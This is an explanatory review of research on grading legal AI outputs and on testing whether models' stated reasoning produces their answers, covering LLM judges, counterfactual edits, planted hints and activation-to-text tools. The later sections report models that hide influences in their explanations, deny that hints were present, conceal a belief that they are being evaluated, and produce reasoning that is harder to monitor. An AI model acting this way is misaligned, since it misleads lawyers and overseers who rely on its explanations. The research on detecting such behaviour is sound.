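Experienced lawyers may recognise a good argument without being able to list in advance what makes it good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading with a checklist misses something that a simple preference captures. It used 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written a checklist for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the checklist or chose the better answer in each pair. The 51 lawyers gave 1,539 scores and 1,530 preferences.

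Preferences matched the intended order better than checklist scores did. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of pairs, while its checklist score was higher in 54.2%; chance would give 50%. Preferences also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for the checklist.

The checklists failed mainly because their items didn't distinguish between the answers. In about three quarters of comparisons, both answers got the same score on an item. A checklist that only requires an answer to mention certain points will not distinguish a shallow treatment from a deep one.

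But the lawyers may simply have preferred longer answers. The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had lawyers redo 300 of their comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If length helps an answer as much as it hurts the other when reversed, the two effects can be separated. Let *L* be the advantage from length and *Q* the advantage from everything else. Then

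0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437,

so *L* is 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer in about 57% of pairs. That is barely above the checklist's 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs and length may have affected the checklist scores too. Yang and colleagues caution that longer answers may really contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting may have changed more than the length.

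A preference between two explanations also doesn't show that either is sound. If both justify the answer "Vermont law" with the invented rule that courts always apply the law of the place of the accident, the grader still prefers one of them.

As a judge, GPT-5.4 did worse than the lawyers with both methods. It preferred the higher-level answer in 59.9% of pairs, and with the checklist it gave that answer the higher score in only 42.7%, which is below chance. The checklists include deductions for faults such as irrelevant material, and GPT-5.4's deductions cancelled out the extra points that the better answers had earned. Removing the deductions improved GPT-5.4's results substantially but hardly changed the lawyers' results, so GPT-5.4 must have applied the deductions differently.

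### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Fan and colleagues make the strongest claim for LLM judges. Their LEXAM collection includes 2,841 open questions from Zurich law exams, with model answers by the professors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each score a response against the professor's answer. The final score is the lowest of the three, which makes it harder for one lenient judge to pass a bad response.

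Three legal experts scored 50 of the same answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when one expert is consistently stricter than another. Two experts' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average.

Fan and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or the combined judge came closer to the average of the other two experts. In the three comparisons, the judge came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. They conclude that the judge is a "statistically justified replacement" for human graders on these questions.

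How much this test proves depends on how noisy the experts are. Imagine a program that gives every answer the same average mark. Let ρ be the share of variation in the experts' scores that reflects real differences between answers, and set the total variance to 1. The squared distance from the average of the two remaining experts is then, in expectation,

- 1.5(1 − ρ) for the left-out expert, and
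- ρ + 0.5(1 − ρ) for the program.

With ρ = 0.49, a rough value for the Zurich experts, the distances are 0.77 for an expert and 0.75 for the program, so the program would do about as well as an expert without reading the answers. The judge did clearly better, winning 68% to 74% of the time, so its scores must reflect real differences in quality. With ρ = 0.09, the alpha of the students who rated the human rights analyses, the distances are 1.37 for a student and 0.55 for the program, which would easily beat all three students. When human graders barely agree, a judge can therefore pass this test by giving every answer a middling score.

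Fan and colleagues also found that their judges differed most from the experts on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about. Those are the answers on which a court or an exam board would most want a second opinion.

### Why agreement between judges is not validity

Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rate GPT-5.4's human rights analyses on the same criteria that three law students had used. On comprehensiveness, the model judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the judges' correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

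Like human annotators, LLM judges can agree because they make the same mistake. If all three gave higher marks to longer steps or to familiar phrases from the Court's case law, they would agree closely without measuring the quality of the argument. Language models learn from similar texts, so they are likely to share such biases. A shared bias may explain why, with two of the three prompts, the judges rated the treatment of the legitimate aim lowest, while the students saw the biggest problems in the necessity step.

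The judges' higher agreement may also be partly a statistical effect of missing steps, which score 0. Under the plain prompt, the judges marked 8% of the steps as missing, while the students marked 4%. If the judges agreed on which steps were missing, those zeros would raise alpha even if the judges agreed on little else.

The correlations are low partly because the students' ratings were unreliable. Their average rating had a reliability of only about 0.23, so even a perfect judge's expected correlation with it would be at most √0.23 = 0.48. Dividing the observed correlations by this maximum gives 0.33 for Claude, 0.50 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for GPT-5.5.

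These corrected values are rough. If the researchers averaged over the four steps as well as the three students, that average was more reliable and the correction should be smaller. The sample is also small. For 60 independent outputs, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.54 around GPT-5.5's original 0.33, and −0.10 to 0.40 around Claude's 0.16. The study gives good reason not to assume that the judges are valid, but it isn't evidence that they are poor, because nobody could have agreed well with the students' ratings.

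The judges agreed with the students much more often on whether each step was present, 96% to 98% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were better at judging it. Nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered "present" would have matched 98% of the students' individual labels and 99% of their majority verdicts.

### Narrow items and overall ratings

| Study | What the graders decide | Experts or students with each other | LLM judges with them |
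|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes or no for each issue and the order, then added up | α = 0.87 | α = 0.62–0.74 (stronger judges) |
| Chlapanis and colleagues (Greek exams) | Three scores from 1 to 10 | α = 0.74 | Soft pairwise accuracy up to 0.86 |
| Fan and colleagues | One score from 0 to 10 | κ = 0.49 | Closer to the other experts on 68–74% of answers |
| Raina and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5 for each step | α = 0.09 | Correlation of 0.16–0.33 |

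Model judges and people agreed far more on the Korean cases than on the human rights cases, partly because the judges had narrower questions to answer. For example, a LEGIT judge is told that the court found no external accident, and has to decide whether the answer discusses this point and reaches the same conclusion. This mostly takes careful reading. To rate how comprehensively GPT-5.4 treated necessity, a judge has to compare two long arguments and decide how much each omission matters, which even lawyers disagree about.

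The studies also differ in ways other than the width of the question. The Korean answers came from 12 models, from very weak to strong, while the human rights analyses all came from GPT-5.4 and were mostly good. Graders agree more easily when answers vary widely in quality. LEGIT's figures also include the outcome points. The comparison between issue trees and single marks is cleaner because the same judges graded answers from the same models both ways, but it measured only the judges' agreement with each other.

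Researchers could also try narrow items on the human rights cases. In *Tergek*, the majority relied on the burden that inspecting every printout would place on prisons. "Discusses the burden of inspecting printouts" is a yes-or-no item that students and LLM judges could probably agree on, and GPT-5.4 would have failed it with all three prompts. The item would also work for an explanation that sides with the dissent, since a model can discuss the burden and still find the ban excessive. Judging whether the model gave the burden its proper weight would require a broader question and probably a grader with more legal training.

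## Experiments on whether the stated reasons produce the answer

A checklist can show that a model mentioned Rhode Island's choice-of-law rule, but not that the rule affected its answer. A model that recalls the textbook's answer can still write out the four correct steps afterwards. A model may also apply the choice-of-law rules competently in computation that readers don't see, then write only that Vermont law applies because the accident happened in Vermont. To find out how a model reached its answer, researchers have to change something, such as a fact in the question or a step in the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

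### Changing the decisive fact

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test of whether a model's explanation predicts its answers. Researchers rewrite the question to change a factor described as decisive in the model's chain-of-thought, then work out which answer the original reasoning implies for the new version. If the model gives that answer, its reasoning counts as faithful.

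Suppose a model explains that Vermont law governs Whitney's waiver because Rhode Island's rule selects the law of the place of injury. If researchers move the accident to New Hampshire, that explanation implies that New Hampshire law governs. A model that still answers "Vermont" was probably not using the reason it gave. But a model that merely associates accidents with local law would also switch to New Hampshire. Researchers could detect that shortcut by moving the lawsuit, instead of the accident, to a state with a different rule.

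Passing the test doesn't prove that the original explanation was faithful. A model that saw Whitney's case in training may have recalled the original answer, and reasoned properly only when the altered facts left it nothing to recall. A model can also fail the test because of an unrelated mistake on the altered version. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside.

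Researchers can also look for inconsistency without knowing which fact was decisive. They ask a question in two opposite forms, such as whether Marla is domiciled in Colorado rather than Montana, and whether she is domiciled in Montana rather than Colorado. A model that answers yes both times, with a fluent argument each time, probably wrote at least one of the arguments to fit an answer it had reached some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions on standard tests. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

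### Deleting facts from American appeals

Han and colleagues changed the facts of real cases to test whether AI research tools could reason without copying the original opinions, which the tools could find on the web. Annotators ranked every fact in a case by its influence on the court's answer. The researchers then deleted the most important, second most important or least important fact and had a tool write a new analysis for the side that had won. They expected that a model that understood the ruling would need a different but still valid argument after losing a key fact, and could keep much the same argument after losing a trivial one.

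The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 4, that lawyers and paralegals gave GPT-4o Deep Research. The numbers of texts are calculated from the published percentages for each score.

| Version of the case | Texts | Citation relevance | Constraint extraction | Argument validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts, winning side | 24 | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Without the most important fact | 17 | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
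| Without the second most important | 16 | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Without the least important | 16 | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| All facts, losing side | 12 | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

GPT-4o's validity score fell by 0.43 points without the most important fact and by 0.39 without the least important. Han and colleagues conclude that the tools become brittle when they lose important facts, but GPT-4o's score fell almost as much when the missing fact hardly mattered to the court. Something common to all the deletions may have lowered its scores. The gaps may have made the story harder to follow, and the prompt for these tasks also included an instruction not to repeat the court's method word for word. Gemini Deep Research came closer to the expected pattern, scoring 2.17 without either key fact and 2.60 without the least important, but the 2.60 is an average of only five texts.

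The sample sizes are uncertain. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o wrote 50 analyses for each side of the original cases and 15 for each deletion. But 15 whole-number scores can't average 2.65 or 2.69, and the groups listed in the paper add up to 312 texts, not the stated 292. If we use the smaller sample sizes in the table and treat the groups as independent, the fall in validity after deleting the key fact has a 95% margin of error of 0.44, about as large as the fall itself. The three deletions combined lowered validity by 0.43, with a margin of 0.36, so deletion or the changed prompt probably had some effect. Deleting the key fact and deleting the trivial one differed by only 0.04, with a margin of 0.67. A fact's importance could therefore have a large effect that doesn't show up in these data, especially as the annotators agreed less on validity than on the other criteria.

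A larger sample would still not make this a test of faithfulness, because the prompt fixed which side the tool had to support. Only the quality of its argument could change, not its answer, and a lower score is hard to interpret. One of the cases concerns Robert McEwen, who lost his tenured post at a Nebraska state college. Exactly ten days after the district court's ruling, he asked the court to change its judgment. The appeal depended on whether a statute that allows ten days for such motions applied to him. If an annotator deleted the date of his motion, a careful lawyer on McEwen's side would have to write "if he filed in time", which is a weaker but honest argument. The lower score would then be a sign that the lawyer had paid attention to the facts. Researchers could learn more by letting the tool choose a side, or by checking whether the arguments that relied on the deleted fact disappear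 from the new text.

The texts for the losing side bear more directly on faithfulness. Eight of the 12 still got 3 points for validity. Two got 0 on all three criteria, which may have been because they had no citations, since the grading rules prescribe that score for such texts. The other ten averaged 2.70 for validity, about the same as the texts with a deleted fact. So GPT-4o could write a reasonable argument for either side on request. A reader who sees only one such argument can't tell whether the tool reached its conclusion through that reasoning or was given the conclusion first.

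Grading with language models would make larger samples affordable, but the models did poorly on these texts. For GPT-4o's texts arguing the losing side, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's validity scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' scores, perhaps partly because the two zeros are easy to spot. For GPT-4o's other texts, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.05.

### Passages that change a classifier's prediction

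A classifier outputs a probability, so researchers can measure how much deleting text changes its prediction. Namazov and colleagues did this with Legal-BERT, which they had fine-tuned to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation (macro F1 of 0.77). Two techniques, MaRC and ISR, selected the passages for the legal expert to judge.

Let *p*(all) be the classifier's confidence in its prediction when it reads the whole text, *p*(passages) its confidence when it reads only the selected passages, *p*(rest) its confidence when it reads everything else, and *p*(blank) its confidence when it reads a blank text. If confidence is highest for the whole text and lowest for the blank one, the paper's two faithfulness measures reduce to

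sufficiency = [*p*(passages) − *p*(blank)] / [*p*(all) − *p*(blank)]

comprehensiveness = [*p*(all) − *p*(rest)] / [*p*(all) − *p*(blank)].

For example, suppose the classifier assigns a 90% probability to a violation when given the whole case and 50% when given a blank text. If the probability is 74% with the passages alone, sufficiency is 0.60. If it is 59% without them, comprehensiveness is 0.78. These are close to the average scores for MaRC.

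The table compares these measures with the expert's verdicts on ten cases. A case failed both tests if its passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to infer one.

| Technique | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |

Namazov and colleagues write that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from the expert's "despite strong faithfulness scores". That description fits MaRC, but ISR was barely better than random on sufficiency. MaRC's scores also partly result from its design, because it searches for passages that keep the classifier's confidence high on their own and lower it when removed. ISR tries several methods on each case and keeps the one whose passages change the prediction most when removed, which favours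 it on comprehensiveness. In another test, the researchers removed the words each technique ranked highest and retrained the classifier. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, so which technique ranks higher depends on the measure.

Broken fragments explain much of the expert's verdict. The passages that ISR selected from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about an eviction in Moscow, include "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28". Another expert's selections were shorter in total than MaRC's but far more informative, so brevity was not the problem. That expert selected whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches.

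More than half of the 25 printed fragments from *Malayevy* contain a paragraph number. If Legal-BERT responds to the breaks between paragraphs, the fragments correctly show what it relied on, but those breaks are worthless as a legal reason, and the expert was right to reject them. If it doesn't, ISR has picked the wrong words, as its low sufficiency score also suggests. Showing the expert the full sentence around each fragment would help distinguish bad legal grounds from bad excerpts. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for MaRC's failure rate runs from 40% to 89%.

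### Trade secret cases with computed answers

Lawyers may disagree about which facts matter in a real case and how much they matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating artificial trade secret cases and giving the models formal rules that determine every answer. Each case is a set of *factors*, standard facts that favour one side. A party that wants to avoid being bound by a precedent looks for *distinctions*, differences that make the precedent a poor analogy.

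In the researchers' example, a company with no security measures sues a former employee for stealing its secrets. The precedent is a case won by another company, which had extensive security measures but had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. The models had three tasks.

1. List all distinctions. There are two here: the earlier company's security measures, and the current company's failure to take any.
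2. For a given distinction, decide whether one party can emphasise it and whether the other can downplay it. The defendant can emphasise the earlier company's security measures, because nothing in the current case shows an effort to keep the information secret. The plaintiff could downplay them only by pointing to another fact that does show such an effort, and has none.
3. List all *significant* distinctions, which one party can emphasise and the other can't downplay. Both qualify. The waiver in the precedent doesn't help to downplay the current company's failure, because it is weak evidence of carelessness and the strong security measures cancel it.

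A program computed the right answers for 253 test items per task.

| Model (2025) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The large drop on Task 3 is partly due to the scoring, which counts an answer only if the whole set is exactly right. One item that Zhang and colleagues print has four distinctions. If a model judged four distinctions independently, scores of 11% to 34% would mean that it judged 58% to 76% of them correctly. For the reasoning version of Qwen3, the scoring accounts for nearly all of the drop, since a model that is right 79% of the time on single distinctions would get all four right 38% of the time. For GPT-5, the same calculation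 gives 72%, far above its actual 23%, so GPT-5 did have trouble combining the steps.

Even with formal rules, a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In the security example, a model that ignored the rules and called every distinction significant would answer Task 3 correctly. But this shortcut must rarely work on the whole set, because the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 found every distinction on Task 1 but got nothing right on Task 3.

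The two versions of Qwen3 also give some evidence about what written reasoning contributes. It made no difference on Task 1. On Task 2, which has four possible answers, the version without it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The versions also differ in training, so the gap isn't purely an effect of writing out steps. In the printed trace from gpt-oss-120b, readers can follow an error from its source to the answer. The model overlooked a fact in the precedent that would have let a party downplay a distinction, and therefore listed the distinction as significant. We would expect this if the trace produced the answer, but a single example can't establish that it did.

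Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models reasoned longer on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) on wrong Task 2 answers and 3,081 on right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used slightly fewer tokens on wrong answers. Harder items probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so the pattern doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

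### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A cleaner experiment keeps the model the same and alters its chain-of-thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially by task.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting the reasoning short, which tests whether a model needs it, from inserting a mistake, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. For the ski question, researchers could replace the third step with "Rhode Island's rule selects the law of the court's own state" and let the model continue. If it concludes that Rhode Island law applies, the written step had an effect. If it still concludes that Vermont law applies, the step may not influence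 the answer, or the model may have corrected the mistake without writing so, using legal knowledge that its text doesn't contain.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the role of reasoning to task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews similar findings from other work, in which reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but can also be "performative", when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Qwen3's results fit this pattern, since its non-reasoning version could do Task 1 unaided but could not do Task 3 at all.

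If difficulty matters in this way, explanations of textbook questions may become less informative as models improve. Glannon's questions were hard for the fine-tuned Llama-2. A model that gets nearly every bar exam question right may reach the answer to Whitney's case immediately and add its reasons afterwards.

Researchers can also alter the model instead of the text, by making it unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined whether training a model to do better on one type of faithfulness test also improves its results on others. It found an asymmetric relationship between tests that edit the text and tests that edit the model's knowledge, so a good result on one type is not a substitute for the other.

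### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Most studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models often changed their answers to match, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned the bias. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later cases in which reasoning models denied that a question contained any hint, although they had used it.

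In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions from general academic and graduate science tests. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted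 this share better than its size did.

When the hint was a suggestion from the user, models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. Such hints are common in legal work because lawyers often tell the model which result the client wants. If the lawyer writes that Whitney's waiver is surely valid, the model may choose Vermont law because of that remark and then cite *Klaxon*. The explanation would match Glannon's analysis because the hint happened to be right.

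Unmentioned hints may be most common when the answer is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These figures may not hold for legal questions, but an expert who checks only the explanations of right answers would be reviewing the cases where such hints are hardest to detect.

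The percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints from users, the chance-corrected agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06.

An explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider Vermont law first, and the choice-of-law rules might then decide the matter. The explanation would be incomplete, but the reasons in it would have helped produce the answer.

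Planted hints also test only for influences that researchers thought of in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for unfaithful explanations in ordinary use by changing parts of the prompt and observing how the model responded. Sometimes the model gave a wrong cause for its choice. Other times it said nothing false, but its chain-of-thought left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what it would do. The Llama-2 explanation that never states Rhode Island's own rule has a gap of this kind. Comparing it with Glannon shows that the rule is missing, but not what the model relied on instead.

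### Reasoning that the reader never sees

In many current systems, experts grade an explanation that is separate from the reasoning the model generated before it. When Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict human rights judgments, the model used an average of 1,709 hidden reasoning tokens per case with the plain prompt, 2,016 with the expert prompt and 3,550 with the guide prompt. The visible assessments took 963 to 1,341 tokens, so hidden reasoning made up between 56% and 74% of the tokens generated.

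OpenAI doesn't release this reasoning and at most provides a short summary, which was empty in half of the cases with the plain prompt. Raina and colleagues therefore had the law students grade only the visible assessment, and compared the hidden reasoning to a court's undisclosed deliberations. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4 may have considered the burden of inspecting every printout and left it out of its assessment, or it may never have considered it. The students' low marks for necessity are justified either way, but they don't show which happened.

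A model's hidden reasoning can acknowledge an influence that its visible answer omits. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed, which are the part a lawyer reads. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though some of it may arise because answers are shorter and users rarely ask what influenced them.

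Access to a model's full written reasoning would not be enough to establish whether its stated reasons produced the answer, because a model may also think without writing anything down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain-of-thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), argues that such changes make it more urgent to inspect a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

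### Translating internal activity into text

Lists of activations mean nothing to a lawyer, so researchers have built tools that translate them into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a written description *t*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only *t* and tries to recover the activation:

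*h* → *t* → *ĥ*

The researchers train the two copies together to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Omitting important information from the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

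For the ski question, one could translate the model's activations into text just before it writes its first step. If the text already contained "Vermont law", the four steps probably came too late to produce the answer. If it contained only the parties and the place of the accident, and the answer appeared after the step about Rhode Island's rule, the explanation would be a more credible account of how the model decided.

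But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could contain a false detail that helps the reconstructor. Information can also be present in an activation without affecting the answer. A model that reads about an accident in Vermont will represent "Vermont" somewhere, whichever law it applies. Researchers would still have to alter the activation and see whether the answer changes.

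Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text is turning out to be workable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools, though his team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. However, *Would this change your answer?* tested interpretability tools on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that they did not improve explanations of its behaviour, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.
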